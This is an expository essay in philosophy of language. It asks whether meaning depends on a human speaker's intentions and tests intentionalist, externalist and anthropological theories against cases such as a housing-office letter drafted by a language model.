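# Meaning without the human speaker at its centre: distributed and hybrid theories of language, society and agency

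## What does it mean to take the human speaker out of the centre of meaning?

Theories of meaning try to explain how sounds and marks come to be about anything. One influential family of theories starts from the human speaker and holds that words mean what they do because people intend something by them. Other proposals, from philosophy, anthropology, linguistics and the study of technology, extend the explanation to other people, tools, documents, institutions and the exchange itself. These proposals decentralise the human, in that they explain language, society or action without making the individual human's mind the starting point. The idea is older than computers that write, but those computers have given it practical importance.

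In an invented case, a person waiting for a council flat gets a letter from the housing office that reads, "Your application is complete." A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, drafted the letter from the case file. A clerk glanced at the draft, one of about forty that morning, and released it. The letter went out under the office's name, without a signature.

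What gives that sentence its meaning? Under the office's procedures, an application is complete once every required document is on file and assessment can start. The applicant might well take "complete" to mean that the wait is over. The clerk hardly read the sentence, and the office itself has no thoughts to express. Yet the sentence clearly means something, and an applicant who stops looking for an old payslip because of it is acting sensibly.

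Semantics describes what expressions mean, while metasemantics studies what makes them have those meanings. *Theories of Meaning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist, who can describe a community's table manners or ask what it is about the community that makes those its manners and not some others. The philosopher David Lewis warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". Disputes about the place of the human speaker belong mostly to metasemantics, so two people can agree on what every word means and still disagree about what gives the words those meanings.

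### The speaker-centred picture

In the everyday picture of meaning, someone wants a cup of tea, finds words for the wish, and says "I'd like a cup of tea" to communicate it. In *Automation in Communication*, Wee calls this the "personalist view of meaning", a term he takes from the anthropologist Alessandro Duranti. On this view, the intention forms inside the person first, and the words then convey it.

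The philosopher Paul Grice gave the picture its exact form in *Meaning* (1957), which begins with two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, nobody can add "but he hadn't got measles" without contradiction. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and set out to explain what the second consists in.

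On Grice's account, to mean something is to intend to produce a belief in an audience through their recognition of that intention. Intending to produce the belief is not enough. If a person leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B, it seems wrong to say that the person meant by it that B is the murderer. It is also not enough for the audience to recognise the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he has shown her this, not told her. The recognition must help produce the belief, as Grice illustrates by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man who comes across a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with the man's wife will grow suspicious even if he finds it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he takes it as an attempt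 to inform him and not as a doodle.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out the resulting analysis as three conditions. A speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends:

1. that an audience come to believe something, or respond in some way;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the recognition be part of why the audience believes or responds.

An intention with this structure is a communicative intention. Speaker meaning is what a person means by uttering something, as distinct from what the words say. Grice added that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason for their response, not merely cause it. If somebody automatically blushed on recognising that a special grunt was intended to make them blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

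At first, Grice's analysis handles the clerk better than one might expect, because it does not require a conscious plan. People count as intending what their words normally convey unless there is good reason to think otherwise, so many officials sign form letters with little attention and still mean them. A clerk who never took in the sentence is a harder case, because it is difficult to find any intention for the presumption to describe. Grice noticed a similar problem with traffic lights. When a light changes to red, the change means that the traffic is to stop, but he thought it "very unnatural" to say that somebody, such as the Corporation, meant this by it. Even so, there seemed to him to be some reference to somebody's intentions. He left open whose intentions they were and how they were connected to the light. The same questions arise when a letter leaves an office without a signature.

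The analysis also starts with what a speaker means on a particular occasion and uses that to explain what words mean in general. As a "first shot", Grice equated an expression's general meaning with what people intend to bring about by using it. This doesn't explain how a speaker and a hearer who have never met come to expect the same thing of the same words. Lewis explained it with an account of convention. In some situations, people need to match their choices even though no choice is better in itself. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, give the example of driving, where right and left work equally well as long as everyone picks the same side.

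*Convention* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives a 1969 definition of a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to. Their preferences roughly agree, and everyone wants general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. A different regularity would have worked as well if nearly everyone had followed it instead. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention can arise without any agreement, because a lucky first success can set a precedent that leads people to expect the same behaviour again.

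Signals work the same way. In the story of Paul Revere, as Lepore and Stone retell it, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well. The lanterns mean what they do because the sexton and Revere each expect the other to follow the same code. In 1975 Lewis offered a more general formula for whole languages. In his account, a language is a function that assigns truth conditions to sentences, and a population uses a given language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communicating. Speakers try to avoid sentences that are false in the language, and hearers believe that what they are told is true in it.

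Critics object that other people's truthfulness gives a speaker a reason to be truthful only if the speaker wants them to believe the truth, which liars do not. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the explanation was backwards, since creatures would need a language before they could have conventions.

Even so, Lewis already makes meaning depend on more than the individual. The clerk cannot make "complete" mean "refused" by wishing it. But meaning still depends on human minds, because a convention of this kind consists of people's preferences and expectations. Ruth Millikan's rival account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside Lewis's, does not require these. For Millikan, a convention is a pattern that a population reproduces largely because there is a precedent for it, and reasoning plays no essential part. If Millikan is right, a copier with no expectations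 of anybody might help to pass on a convention, though on Lewis's account it could not be a party to one.

### Four things people call "meaning"

Some of the quarrel over machine-written text comes from running together four things that the letter keeps conveniently distinct.

*Literal content* is what a sentence expresses on an occasion of use, and it can be true or false. It depends on the words and on the setting. "Your" refers to the person who gets the letter, and "complete" has to be judged by a standard. By the office's standard, the sentence is true if the required documents are on file.

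Speaker meaning can go well beyond literal content. A speaker who chooses guarded words about seeing something red may imply some doubt about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, the speaker can cancel the implication by adding that no doubt was intended. A clerk who did read the letter might have meant "so please stop ringing us" by it. If nobody meant anything by the sentence, there may be no speaker meaning, although the literal content still seems to be there for anyone who can read English.

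The office also performs an *act* by sending the letter. It informs the applicant, and perhaps certifies something. Such acts create *commitments*, which the party that spoke must then defend, honour or withdraw. If a payslip turns out to be missing, the applicant can point to the letter, and the office has to stand by it or take it back. Leighton points out that officials who say "I hereby sentence you" do something meaningful partly because of their role and the surrounding practice. Leighton also separates responding to norms from owning them. A language model that produces a corrected letter after a complaint is responding to a norm, but the office has to answer for the first letter.

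The *shared pattern of use* is how people regularly use and understand an expression. Lewis's account of convention is one theory of what makes such a pattern more than a coincidence. Housing staff use "complete" for a file that is ready for assessment, while applicants more often hear it used for things that are finished. When both patterns apply to the same letter, even its literal content is open to argument.

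Suppose the clerk had never looked at the draft. On most accounts, its literal content would not change. Speaker meaning would disappear or be very hard to find. The office would probably still be committed to what the letter says. One such letter would not change the shared pattern of use, but a hundred thousand might. The question "Did the sentence mean anything?" has no single answer until we specify which of these we are asking about.

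### What moves, and how far

Decentralising the human takes a different form in each domain. In the study of language, the speaker's intention loses its privileged place. In the study of society, the human actor does, so an explanation of how the applicant reached the top of the list would mention the checklist, the database and the letter template alongside the staff. In the study of agency, the individual will loses its privileged place. The office sent the letter, but it is hard to name the person who decided on that sentence, because a manager bought the software, the model generated the wording, and the clerk released a batch. Wee describes humans and machines working together on a message in much this way.

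One can accept some of these positions and reject others. For example, one can hold that offices act, and that no single employee's will explains what they do, while insisting that words get their content from what individual people think. Taking the speaker out of the centre also leaves the speaker in the account, so any good account of the letter still includes the clerk.

The proposals also differ in strength, and three claims need separating.

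The weak claim is that factors outside the speaker help to determine meaning. Two speakers could therefore be alike in everything inside their heads and still mean different things, because their surroundings or communities differ. Philosophers call this view externalism. It goes further than the familiar point that context helps hearers to understand. Grice observed that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump, but in that example the fire is only evidence of the man's intention, which determines what he means.

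The middle claim is that artefacts and institutions are part of what fixes meaning. Suppose the housing office adds a seventh document to a checklist of six. The next morning, the same model drafts the same sentence saying that a file is complete, and the same clerk, who hasn't heard of the change, releases it. The sentence is now false of a file that would have passed the day before. The checklist seems to help determine what "complete" means in that letter.

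One objection is that the sentence meant "everything the office requires is on file" on both days, and only the requirements changed. Another, following Lewis, is that the checklist matters only because people expect one another to go by it, so the meaning still depends indirectly on their minds. The middle claim needs cases where the document or the institution contributes something that even a complete list of those people's attitudes would leave out. One possible case is a checklist that nobody in the office could recite from memory.

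The strong claim is that meaning needs no human mind at all. An unread letter does not establish this. Nobody may have intended that particular sentence, but millions of people speak the language it is written in, and some of them set up the office. Supporting the strong claim would require finding meaning in a system that did not depend on human minds, past or present, which would be much harder. People arguing about machines often conclude that meaning needs no one because no one meant a particular sentence, but that does not follow.

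### What a language model does, and what is in dispute

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how these models work. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A likely token is added to the end of the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these predictions on a body of text that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining adjusts it further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. For the letter,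 the office's software would supply an instruction and the case file as the opening text. The model would then add "Your", "application" and "is", and the probabilities of "complete" and "incomplete" as the next token would depend on all the preceding text.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot do anything more interesting than predict tokens because that is how it works. This inference ignores posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full description of what the system does. The mechanism doesn't establish that fluent text shows a mind at work, either.

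Leighton argues that the parties to the dispute differ less over how language models function than over how to interpret it, and this is largely right. But Leighton goes too far in adding that most of them agree the models have no mental states, since Millière and Buckner report a serious proposal to credit models with beliefs and intentions where that best explains their behaviour. The parties also disagree sharply about whether the models' outputs mean anything. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, whom Leighton cites, hold that the outputs are literally meaningless. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg holds that the outputs can have semantic content even though the models lack conscious understanding, because the models can defer to the linguistic community, using words to mean whatever it means by them.

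Borg's position is at least coherent, because something can be meaningful without being conscious. Maps and diagrams have content, and people check them for mistakes, but nobody thinks they are aware of what they show. Calling the letter's sentence meaningful therefore does not credit the model with an inner life. Meaningful things can also be unreliable. Grice's bus bell still means that the bus is full when the conductor has miscounted, and if the payslip was never on file, the housing office's sentence is meaningful but false.

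## How much does a word's meaning depend on other people and institutions?

The case for externalism rests largely on a few thought experiments from the 1970s. In each, everything in a speaker's mind stays the same while something outside it changes, and the question is whether the speaker's words still apply to the same things. This method persuaded most philosophers. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025). But the outside factor may be a liquid, a botanist, a chain of gossip or a rule, and only some of these involve other people.

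### The same mind with a different liquid

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) challenges two assumptions that philosophers had usually made together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain narrow psychological state, one that doesn't require anything besides the thinker to exist. Being jealous of Sam isn't narrow, because Sam has to exist. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions hold, the words of two speakers in the same narrow state must be true of the same things.

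Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people also speak English. The liquid they call "water" tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, a man on Earth named Oscar has a counterpart, Twin Oscar, with the same appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" is nevertheless true only of H₂O, and Twin Oscar's only of XYZ. The two men are therefore in the same narrow psychological state while their words have different extensions, so the two assumptions can't both be right.

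Why not say that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed it? Putnam answers by describing how people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", which sets a standard. Anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. (If the glass turns out to hold gin, the teacher will take the lesson back.) Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take decades of science, so an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could detect. Putnam distinguishes two ways to take the standard, using the idea of a possible world, a way things might have been:

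1. For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" picks out in W.
2. For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" picks out in the actual world.

On the first reading, XYZ would be water in any world where it filled the glass, while on the second it is not water in any world. Putnam thinks that speakers intend the second reading, but he grants that this is a factual claim someone might dispute. So he imagines showing Archimedes a piece of metal that passes every ancient test for gold but behaves unlike other gold when melted. He expects that Archimedes would come to say that it may not be gold. If Archimedes replied that passing the tests is all it takes to be gold, he would be using the word differently. The metal's hidden structure therefore matters because of how speakers use "gold".

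### Borrowing from people who know

Other people matter in Putnam's elm example in a way they don't in the water case, where Oscar had no experts on water to rely on in 1750. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. To answer anyone who insisted on a hidden difference in his mind, he imagined a molecule-for-molecule double on a planet where the two words are swapped. The double means beech by "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

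The difference comes from the people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and others can test whether a ring is gold. A wearer needs to use the word "gold" but doesn't need to know how to test for it. Some words, such as "chair", don't work this way, and "water" didn't until chemistry developed. For the words that do, only the state of the whole community fixes the extension, not anything the average speaker learns. Putnam complained that philosophers had thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use, when many are more like steamships, which need a crew. A wearer who uses "gold" for whatever the testers would call gold is deferring to experts. People can also defer to earlier speakers or to the community as a whole.

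In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. In the first of his thought experiment's three steps, a patient believes many true things about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

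Second, Burge imagines the patient living through the same physical events, feeling the same pains and hearing and speaking the same words at the same moments, but in a community where doctors and dictionary-makers apply "arthritis" more broadly, to various rheumatoid ailments including the one in his thigh. Third, Burge interprets this to mean that the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word doesn't mean arthritis in that community and he has no other word that does. The patient's beliefs therefore differ between the two situations, even though his body and inner experience are the same.

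One can resist the third step by saying that in both communities the patient has a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints. He would then be speaking truly in both, and the doctor would have corrected only his vocabulary, which gives him no reason to abandon his belief. Yet he accepts the correction, and this counts against the private concept. The example would be much less convincing if he had replied, "well, that's what I mean by it".

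This willingness is internal to the patient and can't fully explain what he thinks, because Burge keeps the patient's dispositions the same in both situations. They may explain why the community's use of the word matters to what he thinks, but only that use can explain why his thoughts differ between the two situations.

### Names that pass from person to person

Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. Saul Kripke attacked this view in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, using cases of ignorance and error. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, although the description fits thousands of people. Kripke also imagines that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If a speaker's only belief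 about Gödel is that he proved this result, the description view implies that the speaker has been talking about Schmidt all along, which Kripke thinks is plainly wrong. For a real example, he says he had heard that Dedekind discovered the axioms named after Peano. If so, people who credit Peano with them have a false belief about Peano, not a true one about Dedekind.

Kripke's alternative begins with something like a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone at the far end can refer to that person without remembering who passed on the name. Kripke imagines a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but who later thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain rather than on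 his beliefs about it. The speaker has a smaller role here than in the elm example, since he can be wrong about whom he is deferring to and still refer to the right person.

A causal chain isn't enough to determine what a name refers to. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a causal chain connects the aardvark's name to the emperor, but Kripke isn't referring to the emperor when he uses it. He therefore adds that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. He doesn't explain what having that intention involves, and he claims to offer only a better picture of reference, not a complete theory.

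The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that this intention to follow existing usage was the wrong one to require. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood reports about it and applied the name to the island. He presumably meant to follow existing usage, yet the name now refers to the island. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Evans later turned to naming practices, which are bodies of information that a community publicly associates with a thing. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers draw on what producers supply, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Evans still required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because two practices can share a name. Grindrod explores a version without that requirement, which bears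 on whether machines can inherit reference.

So deference may leave the speaker with little to do. Joining in with a practice requires much less than Grice's communicative intention, and a speaker can do it without knowing who the experts are. But most versions of the theory still require some intention to join in, and the experts are people too. A botanist can tell elms from beeches because she has looked at trees and learned what to look for. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, complain that existing externalist theories are too centred on humans, because philosophers built them around incidental features of how humans communicate. The complaint is fair, since Putnam, Burge and Kripke place part of what fixes reference outside the speaker's head, but much of that part still depends on what other people do.

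### What an office can settle

Botanists have to discover which trees are elms, but a housing office's own rules settle what makes an application complete. The philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, gives such rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for example, moving a knight to a certain square counts as putting the king in check. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a banknote works as money only because people collectively accept it as such. Searle calls a role like the banknote's a status function. The rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as promising, some promises count as legal contracts, and one sort of contract counts as getting married.

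The formula explains why sincerity isn't enough to make such words apply. A couple may mean their vows and tell their friends that they are married, but they aren't married if the law doesn't recognise the ceremony. In the housing office, having the required documents on file (X) counts as having a complete application (Y) under the office's procedures (C), so the clerk who hasn't heard about the seventh document is wrong about which files are complete. *Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) uses the example of a twenty-dollar bill, and describes anyone who believes that it isn't one as "simply mistaken".

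This shows that the office's rules fix what "complete" is true of, though its meaning may stay the same when the checklist changes. Similarly, when Oscar and Twin Oscar each think "I have a headache", "I" picks out different people, but we don't normally say that it has two meanings. Putnam noticed that "water" could be treated the same way, but he chose to count a difference in extension as a difference in meaning. Someone who chooses otherwise can accept everything else about his examples.

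Searle's institutions also depend on minds. Money exists only because people think it is money and intend it to be. Searle's rough test for facts of this kind is to ask whether something could have existed without any conscious agents. Gravity could have, but money couldn't. He adds that institutions presuppose language, since a tribe might have a language without money but could hardly have money without a language. If he is right, language cannot first get its meaning from institutional rules.

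Artefacts such as checklists can still supply details that nobody has in mind. In Searle's account, people's attitudes make "things of this sort" money, so nobody has to consider each note separately. Staff who accept the checklist as a whole can likewise rely on items that none of them remembers. This is good evidence that an artefact can help to fix what a word applies to, though the checklist has this authority only because people accept it.

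### What stays in the head

Searle combined this view of institutions with a firm rejection of externalism. Reviewing *Intentionality* in the London Review of Books, Richard Rorty explained that for Searle each of us is already a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull, so whatever we think must be something such a brain could think. In a statement reproduced in *Searle on externalism* (2012), Searle agrees with Putnam that nobody can define water by listing features such as "clear" and "tasteless", but he suggests that a speaker can define it as whatever is the same liquid as the cause of this visual experience. The world then determines only what meets the condition set by the mind. The two Oscars are physically alike but have different experiences to point to, so Searle holds, as Wenzel reports in *Searle Versus Putnam*, that their mental states have different contents.

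Other internalists look for a narrower kind of content that the two Oscars share. One can think of it as a function from surroundings to extensions, which gives H₂O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. It helps explain why both Oscars go to the well when they are thirsty, and why Burge's patient worries about his thigh and sees the doctor in both communities. The externalist arguments don't rule out such content.

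Externalists can reply that narrow content isn't yet about anything. Until we add the surroundings, the thought the Oscars share is about neither H₂O nor XYZ, so it is neither true nor false. Externalists also don't have to say that meanings exist outside people. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind*, calls Putnam's slogan misleading. On this view, meanings are in the head, but outside reality helps determine which meanings they are. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever point out that a dollar bill has value, but nobody will find what makes it valuable by examining its threads.

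Searle's strategy also works less well for words that people learn only from others. Everyone has seen water, but somebody who has never knowingly seen an elm has to rely on a description like "the tree that other people call an elm". Kripke had already shown how this goes wrong for names. If a speaker's beliefs about his source determined who a name referred to, a man who misremembered where he learned "Cicero" would be talking about the spy known by that name. And if everybody meant by "Gödel" only "the man people credit with the proof", nobody would have credited anyone in particular. An internalist can instead say that the name refers to "whoever is in fact at the start of the chain that brought me this name". That picks out the right person, but the speaker's mind now supplies only the instruction to follow the chain, and the chain determines who that person is.

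Reference can therefore depend on other people, and on things and records that no one has in mind. But these examples all include a speaker who thinks, so they don't show that reference is possible without minds. A thing can also help to fix a word's reference without meaning anything itself, as the liquid in Lake Michigan did for "water" in 1750. The office's checklist, unlike the lake, has words on it, but the fact that it helps to settle what "complete" applies to is no reason to think that the checklist itself means anything by them.

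## Can an utterance have meaning that nobody intended?

The people in the externalists' examples who talk about elms, arthritis and Gödel all mean something by what they say. But anthropologists have described practices in which nobody asks what the speaker meant, and others in which the speaker doesn't choose the words. Alessandro Duranti used such a case in *Intentions, language, and social action in a Samoan context* (1988) to question whether the "personalist view of meaning" holds everywhere. On that view, words convey an intention that the speaker has already formed.

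Wee brings together three objections to this view. First, people often speak out of habit. A guest may ask for tea because it is the usual time for it, or just to be polite. Second, hearers help to construct the intention, sometimes afterwards. In Wee's example, the host remarks an hour later that the guest looks better, and the guest replies that they must really have wanted the tea, although they hadn't felt like it at the time. Third, communities differ in how much a speaker's intention matters to them.

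The first two complaints weaken Grice's account only slightly. Grice didn't require a conscious plan, and a guest who asks for tea out of politeness still intends the host to understand the request. When the host and guest later revise the story, they change their minds about whether the guest wanted tea, not about what the guest asked for. The complaint about communities is more serious, and its best-known evidence comes from a single meeting in Samoa.

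### The visit that never took place

A fono is a formal meeting at which the titleholders of a Samoan village, its chiefs and orators, discuss politics and judge disputes. Duranti recorded several during fieldwork in 1978 and 1979. Some weeks before one of them, an orator had announced that a newly re-elected official would come to present goods to the village assembly. The village spent a good deal preparing for the event, but the official never came. As Wee retells the case, the members of the fono held the orator responsible for embarrassing the village, whether or not he had meant to, and considered fining him heavily and even expelling him.

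In *Famous Theories and Local Theories*, Duranti (1986) reports that neither the orator nor anyone else appealed to his good will or his intentions. The others judged his words by their consequences, such as the council's loss of face, and by his relationship with the person whose message he had delivered. Duranti connects this with other Samoan ideas and practices. The word *uiga* means both "meaning" and "action". Unlike middle-class Western parents, Samoan caregivers don't try to read intentions into a baby's first sounds. Samoans also treat any achievement as the joint work of the performer and the supporters who recognise it, so a prize-winner has to share the prize with them. Duranti thinks they see meaning the same way, as something speaker and audience accomplish together, so that a speaker can't be excused by saying "I didn't mean it".

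The orator's case shows less about meaning than it seems to. He presumably intended to announce a visit, and everyone understood him to be announcing one. The fono disregarded the fact that he hadn't intended the resulting embarrassment, but nobody disputed what he had meant to communicate.

An intentionalist can add that responsibility and content are different. The villagers had to understand the announcement before they could prepare for the visit or blame anybody when it fell through. The announcement would also have meant the same thing if the official had arrived with the goods, which is hard to explain if consequences determine meaning. In *The Anthropology of Intentions* (2015), Duranti discusses the case under the heading of "absolute liability", a legal term for responsibility regardless of what anyone intended, and this seems the right description. The fono is good evidence that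 a speaker's commitments can go beyond the speaker's intentions, as the housing office's may when it sends a letter that nobody has read, but it isn't evidence of content without intention.

Duranti has broader evidence than this one case. In the chapter *The avoidance of intentional discourse* (2014), he reports that titleholders condemn lying but rarely discuss what the liar hoped to achieve. They settle for stock explanations such as drink, even when there is no sign of alcohol. Samoan has words for discussing motives, so people could raise the subject but avoid it. But in English, at least, calling a false statement a lie implies that the speaker didn't believe it. If the Samoan notion is similar, titleholders who condemn a lie have already formed a view of what the liar thought.

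*In and out of intersubjective attunement* (Duranti 2017) answers a related objection from the linguistic anthropologists Jack Sidnell and Nick Enfield. They hold that communities differ in what they say about intentions, but that hearers everywhere still need to work out one another's goals to follow what is going on. Duranti replies that people can hold one another to account for their actions without attributing the kind of intention Grice described. He also questions whether the word "intention" names something found in every culture.

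Danziger (2017), in *Toward an anthropology of intersubjectivity*, partly supports both sides. She reports that the Mopan Maya believe false speech brings material harm whatever the speaker's state of mind. They are therefore reluctant to speak when they are unsure of the facts, and fiction is hard to find among them. So attitudes to intention can change how people talk, as well as how they describe talk. But she points out that no ethnographer has described a community whose interactions an outsider couldn't recognise as interactions. She proposes that a largely unconscious assumption of sociality is universal, that people's dealings with particular minds build on it, and that explicit morals and institutions form a third level on top. Whether "I didn't mean it!" gets someone out of a punishment depends on this third level. If she is right, we can learn little from the fono's verdict about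 how the villagers understood the orator's sentence in the first place.

Duranti has since proposed an "intentional continuum", in which people attend to one another's intentions more in some settings than in others. Danziger ends his book unsure how far he still stands by his earliest claims. The later position is easier to defend, but it means that Grice's analysis still holds for much ordinary talk.

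### Sixteen cowrie shells

Divination is a better test, because the person who utters the words doesn't choose them. The linguist John Du Bois, whose account Wee quotes, describes the Sixteen Cowrie divination of the Yoruba of Nigeria. The diviner shakes a basket of sixteen cowrie shells and counts how many face up. Each possible count, from zero to sixteen, corresponds to a named figure with its own set of verses. The diviner recites that figure's verses until the client finds one that seems relevant to their situation.

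Du Bois points out that the diviner controls neither the wording nor the choice of verses. The wording is traditional, and the diviner memorised it over years of study with a senior diviner. The throw, which nobody controls, determines which verses to recite, and the client then picks the relevant one. The diviner never intends to tell this client this particular thing, yet the client comes away with a message. Du Bois therefore calls divination meaning without intention.

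He thinks that divination also removes the speaker's responsibility, whereas in the fono the orator bore heavy responsibility regardless of his intentions. People may value divination partly for this reason. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, argues that divination can relieve people of responsibility and so free them to act. The post compares divination with the use of algorithms, whose results also seem to come from nobody.

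An intentionalist can reply that the verses had authors, perhaps many over several generations, who presumably meant something by them. This helps explain why the verses have literal content, since they consist of ordinary words from a language that people have long used to communicate. But it doesn't explain the message that the client takes away. Suppose a woman wondering whether to lend her brother money chooses a verse about a trader who trusted a friend and lost his goods. (Both the woman and the verse are invented.) The verse's author may have meant it for anyone who might need it, as the inventor of a proverb does, but didn't mean anything about her brother in particular.

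Another reply is that only the client's inference connects the verse to the brother. She may be learning from the verse as the husband in Grice's example learns from the photograph, without anybody having told her anything. Nothing in the procedure, as Du Bois describes it, would show that she had chosen the wrong verse. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule", which Duranti quotes against the personalist view, also counts against Du Bois. If the relevant verse is whichever one seems relevant to the client, receiving a message is no different from seeming to receive one.

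People who consult diviners would probably reject this description. According to *Customised speech (I)* (2009), most cultures, or at least many, regard divination as a reliable source of true statements about important events, not as an aid to reflection. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* studies the spider divination of the Mambila, in which the diviner may only ask questions with two possible answers. Mambila diviners take contradictory answers to mean that the question was a bad one and that they should explore other possibilities, not that one of the answers is false. Divination can therefore have strict rules and involve more than an individual's hunch. But if every contradiction is treated as further information, it is very hard for an answer to be wrong, so these rules don't refute the inference reply.

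The participants in Yoruba cowrie divination may believe that the verses are intended. The practice draws on a belief in gods called orisha, and a client who thinks an orisha guided the shells believes the message has a sender. Someone who doesn't believe in the orisha has to say that this intention never existed and that the client got the message anyway. To get it, she only needed to treat the verse as addressed to her.

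These replies still leave a fairly modest conclusion, that the verse the diviner recites has literal content although nobody present intends to communicate it. The part about the brother looks more like the client's own conclusion. An example from Leighton supports the modest conclusion without divination. Someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" without intending to communicate anything. On a strict reading of Grice, the note means nothing, yet a passer-by can read it as information about the weather and act on it. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, goes further and argues that a whole community could have a flourishing language although none of its members had any communicative intentions. His argument removes the need for Grice's special kind of intention, but he still thinks that one can't explain linguistic meaning without mentioning minds.

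### Starting from the hearer

Wee's own proposal extends the client's role to hearers in general. He complains that speech act theories and Grice's work leave hearers the passive job of recovering what the speaker intended. Grice's principle of conversation, for example, is an instruction to speakers: "Make your conversational contribution such as is required". Even the sociologist Erving Goffman, who divided the speaker's role into several, left the hearer's role comparatively simple.

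Automated messages make this order of explanation awkward. People disagree about whether machines have minds, but machines plainly produce messages and people respond to them. Wee therefore starts with the hearer's willingness to anthropomorphise, that is, to treat whatever produced the message as more or less like a person. When hearers attribute a communicative intention to it, they do so because of this willingness, and there need not be an actual intention behind the message. Wee keeps speech acts and Grice's ideas about cooperation but wants to rebuild them around what hearers do.

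His simplest example is the sign at the entrance to a car park, which reads "Carpark full" or "86 lots available". A driver has to draw some conclusions from it, such as whether it is worth turning in. But the driver won't treat the sign entirely as a person. If it reads "Carpark full" when there are visibly empty spaces, the driver will decide that the machine is faulty, not that it is trying to deceive anyone.

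If the sensor is broken, a sign showing "86" still means that there are 86 empty spaces, and is wrong, just as Grice's bus bell can be. So its message has what Grice calls nonnatural meaning, unlike a gauge reading, which has meaning in the way that spots mean measles. Grice would therefore look for an intention behind the sign's message.

Wee gives two reasons to doubt that these intentions are the programmer's, though the programmer is the obvious candidate. Computer programs can now write such software, so there may be no human programmer. And a human programmer wouldn't know how many spaces are free this afternoon, which is why sensors are installed.

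Neither reason is decisive. Somebody put the sign at the entrance so that drivers would believe whatever number it displayed, and would believe it because they recognised that the sign was there to inform them. That intention is general, but general intentions can cover cases that nobody has foreseen. A woman who leaves her house to "my eldest grandchild living at my death" may be leaving it to someone she will never meet. Leighton likewise notes that the people who build and deploy a system have communicative aims, and that a strict follower of Grice can call the machine their instrument. Although nobody intended "86" in particular, the general intention behind the car-park sign covers it, so the sign is not an example of meaning that nobody intended.

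This reply is less convincing for the cowries. Whoever devised the procedure may have wanted clients to trust the verses that came up, but nothing connects a verse with a client's brother in the way that sensors connect the number on the car park sign with the spaces. The housing office's letter is somewhere between the two. The office has a general intention to tell applicants how their files stand, but if it lets a language model choose the wording, that intention determines much less of the message than the car park's does.

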